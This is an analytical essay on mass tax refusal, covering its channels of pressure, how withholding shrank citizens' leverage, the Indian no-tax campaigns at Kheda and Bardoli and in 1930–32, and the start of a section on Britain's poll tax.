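# Mass tax refusal and its force when states no longer depend on citizens' taxes

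## How refusing to pay taxes puts pressure on a government

Mass tax refusal is the organised, open refusal of many people to pay a tax, to force a government to change a policy or give up power. Campaigners have used it against colonial rule in India, local charges in Britain and Ireland, military occupation in the West Bank town of Beit Sahour and, since 2021, the junta in Myanmar. The tactic is based on governments' need for money, much of which comes from the people they govern. Some governments need that money far less than others. Oil states rely largely on oil revenue, and a few American counties now get a large part of their income from data centres. If taxes on AI firms and computing power came to supply most of a state's revenue, its citizens would have less money to withhold.

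Tax refusers, unlike evaders, act openly because they want the government and their neighbours to notice. Unlike people who cannot pay, they have the money, or could find it, and withhold it for a political reason. They also break the law, whereas people who vote for a party that promises lower taxes are trying to change it lawfully. These distinctions are less clear in practice. Tax offices record only the debt, and people who could not have paid anyway may join a campaign and give their arrears a political meaning, so a count of refusers based on arrears will usually be too high.

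Refusing to pay taxes appears as "revenue refusal" among the 198 methods of nonviolent struggle catalogued by the American scholar Gene Sharp. The Albert Einstein Institution's *198 Methods of Nonviolent Action* sorts these methods into protest and persuasion, noncooperation, and intervention. The copy of the list at Rise Up Times puts revenue refusal at number 90, among the economic forms of noncooperation, while the Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action* groups it with political forms such as election boycotts and mutiny. Under either classification, it is a method that can coerce, which the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Browse Methods* describes as making it impossible for an opponent to rule or to carry out a policy.

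### Four channels of pressure

Mass tax refusal can hurt a government by reducing its revenue, making it spend more on enforcement, showing publicly that people no longer consent to its rule, and leading officials or politicians to defect.

Tax refusal most obviously puts pressure on a government by reducing its revenue. If a town raises half its budget from a flat household charge and a third of households pay nothing, it is short a sixth of its budget until it collects the arrears or finds the money elsewhere.

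Enforcement also costs money. Officials have to send reminders, book court hearings, serve summonses and perhaps seize belongings. If recovering a £300 debt takes £200 of their time, the government gains only £100. The total cost rises with the number of refusers but hardly at all with the size of each debt. Enforcement can therefore cost much more for a tax billed directly to millions of individuals, as British councils did with the poll tax of 1989 to 1993, than for a tax on a few hundred companies.

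As a withdrawal of consent, tax refusal gets its force from how many people refuse and how openly, and hardly at all from how much money they withhold. Rulers rely on a general belief that most people accept them, and that belief is harder to sustain when every window on a street displays a notice refusing the tax. Tax evasion is hidden, so it does not have this effect. In the theory of the fiscal bargain, rulers grant representation or services in return for taxes they could not otherwise collect cheaply. On this theory, open refusal also shows that taxpayers have withdrawn from the bargain.

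Finally, tax refusal can lead the people who collect taxes to stop. When a village headman resigns rather than auction a neighbour's buffalo, the tax office loses local knowledge it cannot easily replace. Politicians can defect too, usually because they fear losing their seats. This channel probably works best where officials live among the refusers or owe their jobs to the refusers' votes. The government's efforts to counter the other channels can strengthen this one, because harsh enforcement brings in money but may also drive the enforcers to resign.

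### The size of the revenue loss

A little accounting helps with the first of these channels. It is an aid to thinking and not an established model. Let s be the share of all revenue that citizens hand over themselves, p the share of that money which refusers keep back, and c the share of the kept-back money that the government later recovers by enforcement. Then:

share of revenue lost = s × p × (1 − c)

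Suppose citizens hand over 80% of revenue themselves (s = 0.8), refusers withhold 30% of that (p = 0.3), and the government recovers half of the withheld money (c = 0.5). The government loses 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12% of its revenue.

Here p is the share of the tax owed by those who refuse, so if 30% of taxpayers refuse but owe only 10% of the tax, p is 0.1. c depends on how long one waits. It may be close to zero in the first months and high after two years of court orders, so a government can face a bad shortfall early and still get most of the money in the end. Enforcement costs come on top of the loss. Because neither p nor (1 − c) can be larger than 1, the loss can never be larger than s, which is low in rich countries.

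### How withholding took the money out of citizens' hands

Most people in rich countries never pay their main taxes directly to the government. Employers deduct income tax and social security contributions from their pay, and shops collect value-added tax at the till. When an employer or bank deducts tax before the person taxed receives the money, this is called withholding. The firm that sends the tax to the government is called the remitter.

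The system has applied to wages since the Second World War. Before then, only a minority of Americans paid income tax, and they paid it the year after they earned the income. Congress then lowered the exemptions. The number of taxpayers rose sevenfold between 1939 and 1945, according to Tax Notes, and individual returns rose from 26.3 million to 37 million between the 1942 and 1943 filing seasons. Many of the new taxpayers lived on weekly wages and might well have spent the money before a tax bill came.

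The Current Tax Payment Act of 1943 dealt with this without imposing a new tax. From 1 July 1943, employers withheld 20% of pay above an exempt amount. The Senate Finance Committee's *Current Tax Payment Act of 1943* (1943) presented the change partly as a help to taxpayers, since people who lost their jobs or joined the forces would no longer have to pay tax on the previous year's income out of a smaller current one. It also gave the government's reason, that taking the money as people earned it would "make more certain the collection of the revenue".

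Twight's *Evolution of Federal Income Tax Withholding*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, emphasizes that second reason. Public opinion was mostly against universal withholding from 1914 to 1942, and Twight argues that the Act helped weaken limits on the federal government's power to tax. Whatever one thinks of that change, a worker who never holds the money cannot refuse to hand it over. Withholding is also hard to undo. Desai's *What a History of Tax Withholding Tells Us* studies the Act through the legal idea of a "superstatute", an ordinary law that becomes entrenched against later change and affects how lawyers read the Constitution.

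Britain followed within a year. Before the war about 10% of adults paid income tax, according to Tax Adviser's *PAYE* (2025). The Budget of April 1941 added two million taxpayers. Taxation (2011) explains that the Treasury had to pay for the war and hold down inflation while taxing many people who had never budgeted for an income tax bill. The chancellor, Kingsley Wood, had already piloted deduction from pay. Pay As You Earn (PAYE) replaced annual and twice-yearly collection on 6 April 1944, according to HMRC's *Walking the halls of history with History Alice*. In 2023–24 PAYE brought in £409 billion, about 42% of all British taxes.

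### Firms as informants

Employers and banks also report what they pay to whom. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) tries to explain why people in rich countries pay most of the tax they owe, although audits are rare and penalties low. In its model, the government taxes workers through the firm that employs them. The firm and its workers could agree to underreport wages. But a large firm needs accurate payroll and sales records to run, and many employees see those records. Any of them may expose the cheating after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, by a slip in front of an inspector, or for a whistleblower's reward.

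A simple calculation, not taken from the paper, illustrates how fast the risk of exposure grows with a firm's size. If each employee who knows the true books has a 1% chance of exposing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that the secret lasts the year is about 95% with five such employees (0.99 to the fifth power) and below 1% with five hundred. The large firm therefore reports honestly even when the government rarely checks.

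Kleven and colleagues tracked taxes in 14 advanced countries, typically over a century or more. Until about a hundred years ago, governments typically took less than 10% of GDP. The share then rose steeply and levelled off at 35 to 50%. The whole rise came from taxes that can be traced through firms, such as income tax, payroll tax and value-added tax, while customs duties, property taxes and similar taxes did not grow as a share of GDP. The rise could have many causes, and war is the usual rival explanation. Kleven and colleagues reply that countries that stayed out of the great wars followed the same curve, and that war mainly affected the timing.

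Direct measurements of cheating point the same way:

- In the United States, Kleven and colleagues report, evasion runs at 56% on income with little or no outside reporting and below 5% on income with a lot of it.
- In Denmark, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* used a sample of over 40,000 tax filers, half of whom, chosen at random, underwent a thorough audit. Evasion was 0.3% on income that third parties reported and 37% on income that people reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income.
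- The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* attributes $179 billion of the $381 billion that Americans underreported in individual income tax to the thinly reported kinds of income.

All of this concerns people who cheat in secret. Someone who openly declares every penny and then declines to pay has no hidden income for a payroll report to reveal. But the tax office still learns from such reports how much the refuser owes, and often where the wages and bank accounts are, so reporting raises c. Withholding lowers s, because the tax is taken before anyone can refuse to pay it. The American tax authority, the IRS, finds compliance higher with third-party reporting and higher still when tax is also withheld. Kleven and colleagues deliberately limit their model to information, so it should not be read as a theory of why refusal fails.

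When taxes are withheld from wages, an employer could still refuse to send the money to the government. But the law makes the employer liable for it, and refusing would put the business at risk for a cause that may matter only to its workers.

### What rich states live on now

The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* gives the average tax mix of its 38 member countries, most of them rich. The right-hand column adds who normally sends each tax to the government.

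| Tax | Share of tax revenue, 2023 | Usual sender |
|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | Employers, for themselves and their staff |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | Employers for wages; individuals for much other income |
| Value-added tax | 20.5% | Sellers |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | Companies |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8% | Sellers, producers and importers |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | Owners, both households and firms |
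| Other taxes | about 2.5% | Mixed |

Most personal income tax came from wages in all 29 countries that reported a breakdown. The OECD (2025) found that total taxes reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024. Taxes on labour drove the increase, with social security contributions rising as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries. Much of the recent growth in tax has therefore come through payrolls, where workers cannot easily refuse to pay.

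In *Taxing Powerhouses*, a study for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours low taxes, Enache calculates that businesses in the average OECD country owe 37.8% of all tax themselves and send in another 47.4% on behalf of others. That leaves 14.8% for citizens to hand over themselves. Their share is 12.4% in the United States and 14.2% in Britain, and ranges from 1.7% in Lithuania to 43.4% in Costa Rica.

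These remainders are a rough guide to s. They overstate it by including tax that governments withhold from their own civil servants, who can no more refuse than other employees can. They also understate it, because Enache counts the income tax of unincorporated businesses as business tax, although a self-employed plumber who pays it could join a refusal. Enache is also arguing a case about how much business contributes, but other estimates are similar. *Key Issues*, a chapter on the taxation of profit, cites estimates that businesses remitted 88% of tax in Britain in 2006–07 and 78.8% across 24 OECD countries. The second would put s at about 21%. The OECD working paper *Legal tax liability, legal remittance responsibility and tax incidence* stresses that firms may pass the cost of the taxes they remit on to workers, customers or owners, but the power to refuse depends on who holds the money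 when the tax is due.

In fiscal year 2025, individuals in the United States paid $1,064 billion of federal income tax directly, while employers and others withheld $1,919 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Final Monthly Treasury Statement* (2025). The direct payments were 19% of gross receipts, and adding about $90 billion of self-employment tax raises the share to between 20 and 21%. The share was much the same in the first ten months of fiscal 2026. Withheld income and payroll taxes made up $2,506 billion of the $3,655 billion in receipts in the first eight months of that year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). The Treasury receives the withheld money in such bulk that it cannot tell income tax from payroll tax at first and has to estimate the split.

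With s at 0.2, the campaign in the worked example (p = 0.3, c = 0.5) costs the government 3% of its revenue, down from 12%. Even if every direct payer refused, a government that recovered half of the unpaid tax would lose only 10%.

People who pay their taxes directly regain a little leverage at certain times of year, because their payments are concentrated around deadlines. Their refusal would hurt the government in April, when annual returns are due, but would hardly be noticed in July, which has no major deadlines. In July 2026, individuals paid only $18 billion directly, while $161 billion came in through withholding, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). In April, total receipts were $837 billion and the government ran a surplus.

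### Bridging the gap

A government that loses revenue can borrow, create money or raise another tax instead of immediately giving in or cutting spending.

The United States shows how much of its spending a government can cover by borrowing. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) cites Treasury figures showing that the federal government took in $5.40 trillion that year and spent $7.40 trillion. A 12% loss of revenue would have been about $650 billion, a third of the existing deficit. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government was borrowing more than $100 billion a week in October 2026. In 2020, during the pandemic, receipts covered just over half of spending.

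Smaller gaps in revenue attract little notice. The IRS let taxpayers in disaster areas pay late in 2023, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) estimates that this moved about $70 billion into the next fiscal year, or about 1.6% of a year's receipts. This delay understates the pressure a refusal would create, because everyone knew the money was coming. A refusal gives lenders reason to doubt future revenue, and they might ask for higher interest just when the government most needs to borrow. Servicing its debt already cost the US government $1.36 trillion in fiscal 2026, 12% more than the year before.

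A government with its own currency can borrow without a lender outside the state, because its central bank can buy its bonds with newly created money. This risks inflation, which reduces the currency's value for everyone who holds it, including tax refusers. Governments do not use this method freely even in an emergency, as the British Treasury's wartime worry about prices illustrates.

A government may be able to replace lost revenue with another tax sooner than expected, if only a few people or firms have to remit it. American customs duties, which importers pay, rose from $77 billion in fiscal 2024 to $195 billion in fiscal 2025 after the administration raised tariffs. But a replacement tax can also fail. The Supreme Court struck down a large part of those tariffs in 2026, and the Treasury paid back $145 billion. The refund was close to the 3% loss in the American example above, and the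 government covered it by borrowing more.

Few governments have all these alternatives. A town council cannot create money, often needs permission to borrow, and can levy only the taxes the law allows. A poor state may be unable to borrow at an interest rate it can afford, and a colonial or occupying administration may be expected to cover its own costs rather than rely on the treasury at home.

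## The Indian no-tax movements, 1918 to 1932

In the villages of British India, landholders paid their main tax, land revenue, in cash to officials who lived in or near the village. No employer or bank withheld it from their income, so a village that agreed not to pay could keep the money, at least until officials came to seize property instead.

Who owed the tax depended on the province. In most of the Bombay Presidency, a province in western India that included much of Gujarat, small proprietors held their land directly from the government, and each owed a sum that officials had set after a survey. In Bengal, Bihar and parts of Madras and the United Provinces, landlords owed the tax, and the British had long before permanently set the amount under what was called the permanent settlement. Most peasants there paid rent to a landlord and owed the government no land revenue.

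In Bombay, officials reassessed the land revenue of each taluka (a subdivision of a district) about every thirty years, so that the government's share would grow as prices and land values rose and roads improved. In 1930 the Indian Statutory Commission, which the British Parliament had appointed to review India's constitution, published a report on Indian finance by its adviser Walter Layton. Layton found that land revenue had risen by only about 7.5% between 1912–14 and 1927–29, while wholesale prices rose 41%. Landlords and peasants resisted every increase, and some provinces had capped the increase at each reassessment, with a limit of 18.75% in Madras. Revenue officers therefore had one chance in a generation to catch up with prices, and a farmer who accepted a reassessment would pay the higher sum for the next thirty years.

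### Kheda, 1918

Mohandas Gandhi's first large refusal of land revenue, in the Kheda district of Gujarat, arose from a dispute over a bad harvest. The rules let cultivators claim full suspension of the year's payment if the crop was a quarter of normal or less (four annas out of sixteen). Officials put the crop above that level, while the cultivators put it below. Gandhi recalls in *The Kheda Satyagraha*, a chapter of his autobiography, that the government treated the request for arbitration as an insult to its authority. He then advised the Patidars, a caste of landowning farmers, to begin satyagraha, his method of nonviolent resistance.

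The two sides agreed to suspend the tax for the poor. In *End of Kheda Satyagraha*, Gandhi complains that the collector, who ran the district, carried on as if there had been no settlement, and that hardly any of the poor benefited. The people had the right to decide who counted as poor but not the strength to use it. Supporters celebrated, but Gandhi thought the outcome "lacked the essentials of a complete triumph".

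The lawyer Vallabhbhai Patel was one of Gandhi's main colleagues at Kheda. When Patel led the refusal at Bardoli ten years later, the campaign asked for an impartial inquiry and the return of particular fields and jobs. Anyone could check whether the government had met these demands, so a collector had much less room to decide what the settlement meant.

### The reassessment of Bardoli

Bardoli, a taluka in the Surat district, covered 222 square miles and had about 80,000 inhabitants. The British government's fullest account of the dispute is a July 1928 statement in Hansard (1928), the parliamentary record. The old tax assessment was due to expire in July 1927, so a deputy collector began work on a new one in the winter of 1924–25 and proposed an average increase of 30%. Three senior officials then reviewed the proposal in turn, which took more than a year, and reduced the increase to 29%.

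An article in The Wire, an Indian news site, lists the deputy collector's reasons for the increase. Since the last settlement in 1896, the valley had gained a railway and more milk cattle, bullock carts, brick houses and schools. Crop and land prices had risen. The deputy collector also found that the poorest villagers, many of them labourers in debt bondage, were better off than before. The farmers replied that any extra produce came from their own money and labour. The local branch of the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, published its own report arguing that farmers could not bear the increase.

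In March 1927 a deputation of farmers met the member of the Bombay government responsible for revenue. According to the official statement, they came without the figures to support their case and took two months to produce them. In July the government set the average increase at 20%, which it considered lenient, if anything.

Accounts differ on the size of this increase. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Bardoli peasants campaign against the Government of Bombay, 1928* puts it at a nominal 22%, and as much as 60% in some cases. The 60% is compatible with the official 20%, which is an average, because the rise for particular holdings can be much steeper. Some retellings give 30%, but that was only the proposed increase.

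The increase was modest in money terms. The new assessment came to about Rs 6.2 lakh a year (a lakh is 100,000, and Rs 1 lakh was worth £7,500 at the exchange rate in Layton's report). If that was 20% more than the old assessment, the increase was about Rs 1 lakh, or Rs 1.3 for each inhabitant. Layton cites Rs 107 a year as one of the more optimistic estimates of average income in India.

### The pledge and the camps

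In September 1927 a conference of farmers resolved to withhold only the tax increase. The government ordered collection to go ahead, and in January 1928 the farmers invited Patel to lead them. He asked them more than once whether they were ready for the consequences, and warned that if they failed badly they would not rise again for years.

After the government refused to concede anything, a second conference on 12 February resolved that the farmers would now pay nothing until the government either accepted the old amount as full payment or appointed an impartial tribunal. This raised the sum at stake from Rs 1 lakh to Rs 6.2 lakh. It also made backsliding easier to spot, since nobody in the taluka was supposed to pay anything. Hindus and Muslims each took the oath in the name of their own God, and volunteers then carried a written pledge round the villages for people to sign.

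Gandhi had chosen Bardoli in 1922 for a trial of mass civil disobedience, then called it off after a crowd killed policemen at Chauri Chaura, hundreds of miles away. Congress workers stayed on and ran four centres for social and economic work, which Patel later made the core of a network of 16 camps with about 250 volunteers. The headquarters in Bardoli village issued instructions and a daily news bulletin. Messengers carried these to the villages, and people outside the district paid to receive the bulletin. The campaign held few processions, because most people in the taluka already agreed with it, and instead held meetings with songs, prayers and readings from Gandhi.

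### Locked houses and hidden carts

Officials could legally serve a notice on a tax defaulter and then seize cattle and other movable goods. The campaigners tried to make both steps fail. Officials could not legally seize goods after sunset, so families shut themselves indoors with their buffaloes by day and came out at night. Patel worked from about five in the afternoon into the small hours. Villagers took their carts apart and hid the pieces in different places, and some gave up even their brass pots to leave nothing worth taking.

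Officials who got off the train at Bardoli found no bullock cart to carry them. Volunteers followed them from village to village and camped outside their bungalows, and when the police arrested one volunteer, another took over. Villagers who did open their doors to a collector might read aloud from Patel's speeches. The government relied on village headmen to know who owned what. The campaign urged the headmen to speak for their villages and resign their posts, and many did.

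By the government's own account, notices and seizures were not working by the middle of March. Bombay then turned to its strongest legal power, forfeiting land and transferring it to someone else. It began with owners who did not farm their own land, such as moneylenders. They had more to lose and less reason to stand by the farmers, and some paid. The government also brought in new junior staff, along with Pathans, men from the north-west frontier whom the villagers feared. Many of the newcomers were Muslims, and in the database account's interpretation, they were brought in partly to divide the farmers by religion. According to the same account, officials falsely told villagers that prominent neighbours had paid, and showed them fake receipts.

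By mid-May the government had forfeited 1,600 acres, about 1% of the taluka's area, and found new holders for them. The farmers had agreed in advance not to work for any outsider who bought forfeited land. They went on sowing the fields, and women volunteers built huts and lived on land the government had attached.

These measures brought in little money. By the end of May the government had collected about Rs 1.25 lakh. By early July, when the monsoon was interrupting travel, the total had risen by only about Rs 13,000, to Rs 1.38 lakh. That left Rs 4.84 lakh, some 78% of the tax, unpaid five months after it fell due.

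The Bombay government reassessed the neighbouring taluka of Chorasi at the same time as Bardoli, at a slightly higher rate, and described conditions there as "precisely similar". Chorasi had no campaign, and officials collected nine-tenths of the tax in the ordinary way. This is evidence that Bardoli's farmers could have paid, and that most of the unpaid money was a refusal in the strict sense. It is weaker evidence for the government's conclusion that the new rates were fair, since people often pay taxes they resent when they expect to be alone in refusing. Chorasi's farmers had also complained. In the same statement that reported no serious objection from them, the government mentioned that they had joined the deputation of March 1927.

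### Were the villagers coerced?

The government instead attributed the figures to coercion. It told Parliament that by mid-April Patel's organisation had set up a "tyranny" in the taluka, forcing people to stay behind locked doors and using fines, threats and boycotts against anyone inclined to pay and against village staff who kept working. The next day an MP, Lieutenant-Colonel James, asked whether ministers knew that the campaign had "terrorised" the villages (Hansard, 1928).

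The campaign's leaders replied that they had forbidden violence and limited the boycott. They rejected proposals to barricade the roads or puncture officials' tyres. They asked villagers to treat police and officials as friends, and to sell them necessities at the market price but refuse them everything else.

The database's account favours the campaign but supports part of the charge. People who would not sign the pledge faced a social boycott, and officials needed permission from Patel's headquarters to obtain services anywhere in the taluka. Village families depended on their neighbours for labour, credit and marriages, so a boycott was a heavy penalty. Some people must have withheld their tax because they feared one, so the 78% overstates how many refused freely.

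Coercion is still a weak explanation for the campaign as a whole. Some 250 unarmed volunteers could hardly have compelled 80,000 people for six months while the government had the police, the courts and the power to take land. The government also offered protection, and at times relief from fines, to anyone who paid. Few accepted, even in June and July, when the threat of losing land was most real.

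### The August settlement

Ministers in London at first saw no reason to step in. On 13 June Earl Winterton, the under-secretary of state for India, told the Commons that Bombay did not mean to be "deflected by agitation", and pointed out that the province's Legislative Council had voted to approve its policy (Hansard, 1928). Several elected members of the council resigned in sympathy with the farmers. Vithalbhai Patel, Vallabhbhai's brother and president of India's central legislature, pledged money every month and put the farmers' case to the viceroy. On 12 June supporters across India held meetings and raised funds. Even British-owned newspapers began to support the farmers, and the *Pioneer* wrote that no impartial observer could deny that the peasants were in the right.

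In July the governor of Bombay invited Patel to talks. The governor wanted the full new assessment paid before an inquiry under a revenue officer and a judicial officer. Patel accepted an official inquiry if it was judicial in character and heard the farmers' representatives. He also asked for the release of prisoners, the return of forfeited land, payment at market prices for goods the government had taken, and the reinstatement of officials who had lost their posts.

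Chunilal Mehta, a member of the governor's council, found wording that both sides accepted on 4 August. The farmers would pay the old assessment and an intermediary would deposit the disputed increase, so the government could say it had been paid before it granted anything. The farmers got their inquiry and their other demands.

The government appointed R. S. Broomfield, the judge who had sent Gandhi to prison in 1922, and R. M. Maxwell, a revenue official, to conduct the inquiry. Their *Report of the Special Enquiry into the second revision settlement* (Broomfield and Maxwell, 1929) has both Bardoli and Chorasi in its title, so the inquiry also covered Chorasi, the taluka that had paid. The report recommended an increase of 5.7% according to The Wire, or 6.25% according to other accounts. Chorasi's farmers also benefited, although they had not taken the risk of refusing to pay.

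### Why so small a sum moved the government

Bombay had lost very little money. The Rs 4.84 lakh outstanding in July was 0.3% of the province's 1928–29 revenue, which was about Rs 1,522 lakh according to Layton's tables. It was about 1% of the province's land revenue, which varied by far more than that every year. Land revenue was Rs 541 lakh in 1925–26, 467 lakh the next year and 523 lakh the year after, according to figures a later secretary of state gave in Hansard. In 1923–24, receipts from land and irrigation were Rs 44 lakh under budget, about nine times Bardoli's unpaid sum. The government's review, *Bombay 1923-24. A Review of the Administration of the Presidency*, attributed such fluctuations to its policy of suspending or remitting the tax liberally.

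Even the 0.3% was temporary. The settlement provided for payment before the inquiry, so the government eventually recovered nearly all of the withheld money (c in the formula above was close to 1). The campaign won although in the end it cost the treasury almost nothing in unpaid tax.

The lasting cost to the government was the lower assessment. If the old assessment was about Rs 5.2 lakh, cutting the increase from 20% to 5.7% gave up roughly Rs 74,000 a year. Over thirty years that is Rs 22 lakh, or 1.5% of a single year's provincial revenue, which the government could easily afford in one taluka.

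The Bombay government could not so easily afford to lose this revenue everywhere. Land revenue supplied nearly a third of its income, and other talukas would come up for reassessment in their turn. Layton saw no other provincial tax, apart from stamp duties, that was likely to bring in much more. This explains why Bombay fought so hard over Rs 1 lakh, and why the fight became dangerous once newspapers all over India were following it. With each further month, people in other districts learned more about how a refusal worked. Settling quickly, on terms the government could describe as its own, may have seemed the cheaper way to protect the rest of the tax.

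The other forms of pressure mattered at least as much as the withheld revenue. Enforcement took extra police, imported staff and months of officials' time, and by June it was bringing in very little. Tomlinson's *The Political Economy of the Raj 1914-1947* argues that the British could not afford to rule India by force alone and had always depended on some Indian cooperation, which they tried to secure by giving elected Indians a share in government. That policy was already in trouble in 1928 because Indian parties were boycotting the Statutory Commission. The legislators who resigned over Bardoli damaged it further and made it harder for Winterton to cite the council's vote.

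The modesty of the demand also helped. Patel was asking the government to recheck its own calculations, which it could do without giving up any power. It is hard to tell which of these considerations was decisive, because the government spoke publicly about enforcing the law until shortly before it settled. Sixty years later, the Israeli army responded harshly to tax refusal in Beit Sahour, even though the sum at stake there was also small.

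### Salt, the village watch and land, 1930 to 1932

After Bardoli, Congress threatened tax refusal over a far larger demand. In December 1928 it gave Britain a year to accept a constitution that Indian parties had drafted, and resolved that it would otherwise advise the country to refuse taxes. Britain did not accept the constitution within the year, and in 1930 Congress began a campaign of civil disobedience for complete independence.

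Gandhi began the 1930 civil disobedience campaign with the salt tax. The government controlled nearly all salt production and charged 1.25 rupees on every 82 pounds. In March and April 1930 Gandhi walked to the sea at Dandi in Gujarat and picked up untaxed salt, and people along the coasts began to make their own. This was an unusual tax refusal because buyers paid the tax as part of the price of salt and could avoid it only by breaking the government's monopoly. According to Nayar (1995), in *Salt Satyagraha*, soldiers liked to joke that the Empire would "not move an inch" however much salt Indians produced and swallowed.

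The salt protest posed little threat to the government's revenue. Salt brought in about 4% of India's taxes, and few people lived where they could make enough of it to matter. Tomlinson's tables show that its share of the central government's revenue rose from 5.1% in 1929–30 to 6.6% in 1934–35. But the salt protest let people with no land and no tax bill take part in an open refusal, and the government had to choose between arresting them by the thousand and letting them break the law in public.

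In Bihar and Bengal, Congress could not copy the Bardoli campaign, because under the permanent settlement the landlords owed the land revenue, and few of them wanted to risk their estates. Peasants did pay the chaukidari tax, a small local charge for the wages of village watchmen (chaukidars). Many villagers disliked the watchmen, who passed information to the police. Campaigners refused the tax and pressed the watchmen, and the members of the local boards that appointed them, to resign. If they succeeded, the government lost its village informants as well as the money. Officials responded by seizing goods worth far more than the few rupees a household owed, and the police beat people during the seizures. Taking so much for so small a debt was meant to frighten people into paying.

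In Gujarat, farmers in Bardoli and parts of Kheda and Broach again withheld land revenue. The authorities now had a nationwide revolt to put down, and they were harsher than in 1928, forfeiting and selling land with less hesitation. Thousands of families loaded their carts and crossed into neighbouring Baroda, whose Indian ruler governed its internal affairs and where British Indian officials could not seize their cattle. Two years earlier, families had protected their cattle by locking their doors. Leaving was much harder on them, as they camped in fields for months while officials took the houses, crops and land they had left behind.

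According to Hansard (1931), Bardoli taluka owed Rs 3.73 lakh of the year's Rs 5.4 lakh demand on 31 March 1931, as well as Rs 2.58 lakh from the year before. The unpaid share of the year's demand, 69%, was not far below the figure for July 1928. The reduction that the farmers won in 1928 seems to have survived the new conflict, since the demand was close to the roughly Rs 5.5 lakh that a 5.7% rise on the old assessment of Rs 5.2 lakh would give.

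### What the Gandhi–Irwin Pact restored

On 5 March 1931 Gandhi and the viceroy, Lord Irwin, made an agreement under which Congress suspended civil disobedience, including tax refusal, and agreed to take part in talks in London. The government released prisoners who had not committed violence, dropped fines it had not yet collected and withdrew its emergency ordinances. It let people in salt-making areas collect salt for their own use and for sale within their villages, but kept the salt tax.

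The terms of the truce were worse for the Gujarat farmers than those of 1928. The government would return land and goods it still held, but any land sales it had already made would stand. Village officials who had resigned could return only if nobody had permanently filled their posts. In 1928 Patel had recovered even the fields that new holders had taken over. The farmers of 1930 had joined a campaign for India's independence, and their leaders could not delay a national truce until every farmer had recovered everything.

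Payment resumed quickly after the truce. By mid-June Bardoli's debt for the current year had fallen from Rs 3.73 lakh to Rs 1.18 lakh. The secretary of state, William Wedgwood Benn, called that satisfactory, but the Conservative MP who had raised the matter did not. The farmers had paid about Rs 2.55 lakh in eleven weeks of truce, nearly twice what five months of seizures and forfeitures had produced in 1928. How freely they paid is disputable. Congress complained that the police were being used to force payment, and the government appointed an officer to investigate. *Report of the special Officer appointed to enquire in to allegations* (Gorden, 1931) contains the officer's findings.

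The London talks failed to produce an agreement, and Congress resumed civil disobedience at the start of 1932. This time the government was ready, and within days it arrested Gandhi and Patel. It outlawed Congress organisations and seized their buildings and funds. New ordinances gave officials wide powers to detain people and take property. At Bardoli, each village had learned from the headquarters, the bulletin and the messengers that the others were holding out. Once such organisations were illegal, a farmer who refused to pay was much more likely to be doing so alone. The refusals dwindled, and Gandhi ended mass civil disobedience in 1933. Many families who had lost land to buyers recovered it only after 1937, when elections brought a Congress ministry to power in Bombay.

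### Customs overtake land revenue

The campaigners of 1930 were also refusing a tax that British rule depended on less than it once had. Roy's *Fiscal System and Policy from 1858 to 1947* estimates that the land tax made up about half of all government revenue in India in 1858 and only about a fifth in the 1920s. In Layton's figures from the 1929–30 budgets, which cover taxes alone, customs revenue is well above land tax revenue. The last column shows who normally handed the money over.

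| Tax | Crores of rupees | Share of taxes | Recipient | Who handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | 51.2 | 35% | Central government | Importers and exporters |
| Land revenue | 35.5 | 24% | Provinces | Landholders |
| Excise on alcohol and drugs | 19.4 | 13% | Provinces | Licensed makers and sellers |
| Income tax | 16.6 | 11% | Central government | Firms, officials and the well-off |
| Stamp duties | 14.4 | 10% | Provinces | People in lawsuits or buying land |
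| Salt tax | 6.4 | 4% | Central government | Salt producers and dealers |
| Other taxes | 3.1 | 2% | Both | Mixed |

The constitutional reforms of 1919 had given land revenue to the provinces, while customs, income tax and salt revenue went to the central government. The army, which took more than 60% of central spending, therefore did not depend on Gujarat's land revenue. A farmer who withheld it put pressure on the provincial budget, which paid for schools, hospitals, roads and the police.

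Congress could attack customs only indirectly, by persuading people not to buy foreign cloth. It also picketed liquor shops, which threatened the provinces' excise revenue. Buyers break no law by joining such a boycott, and it reduces revenue even when a merchant pays the tax. In the early 1930s, however, its effect on revenue cannot be separated from that of the world depression, which cut India's trade at the same time. Central revenue fell from Rs 96.8 crore in the year to March 1930 to Rs 83.7 crore two years later, according to Tomlinson. The drop of about Rs 13 crore was some 270 times the sum withheld in Bardoli in July 1928.

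The government covered the shortfall by borrowing and raising customs duties. In the year to March 1933, its current revenue again exceeded current spending. By 1934–35, customs supplied 43% of central revenue, up from 17% in 1919–20.

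## Britain's poll tax, 1989 to 1993

The Community Charge, which almost everyone called the poll tax, took effect in Scotland in April 1989 and in England and Wales a year later. It was a flat sum that each adult owed to the local council, whatever their income or the size of their home. It replaced the rates, a property tax dating from 1601 and based on a building's rental value. People received a bill for the new tax, which they could refuse to pay.

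Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government wanted everyone who voted for council spending to pay something towards it, hoping they would then choose thriftier councils. Even the poorest had to pay a fifth of the charge, because rebates stopped at 80%. Thatcher later wrote that, through the tax, an "underclass" had been asked to become "not just dependants but citizens".

Murgatroyd (2000), in *The Popular Politics of the Poll Tax*, followed the tax through Ealing, a suburban London borough. Murgatroyd chaired the local campaign against the tax and later served as its press officer, but often doubts the campaign's claims. In 1988 Ealing's council warned that a family of seven adults paying £522 in rates would owe £1,625 under the new tax. When the bills came, the charge was £435 a head, compared with the government's guide figure of £278. Such a family would therefore owe £3,045 before any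 rebates. About 70% of the public opposed the tax in principle throughout its life.

Most British taxpayers had income tax withheld from their wages, so they had never had to decide whether to pay it. Under the poll tax, about 34 million people had to decide whether to pay.

### The anti-poll tax unions

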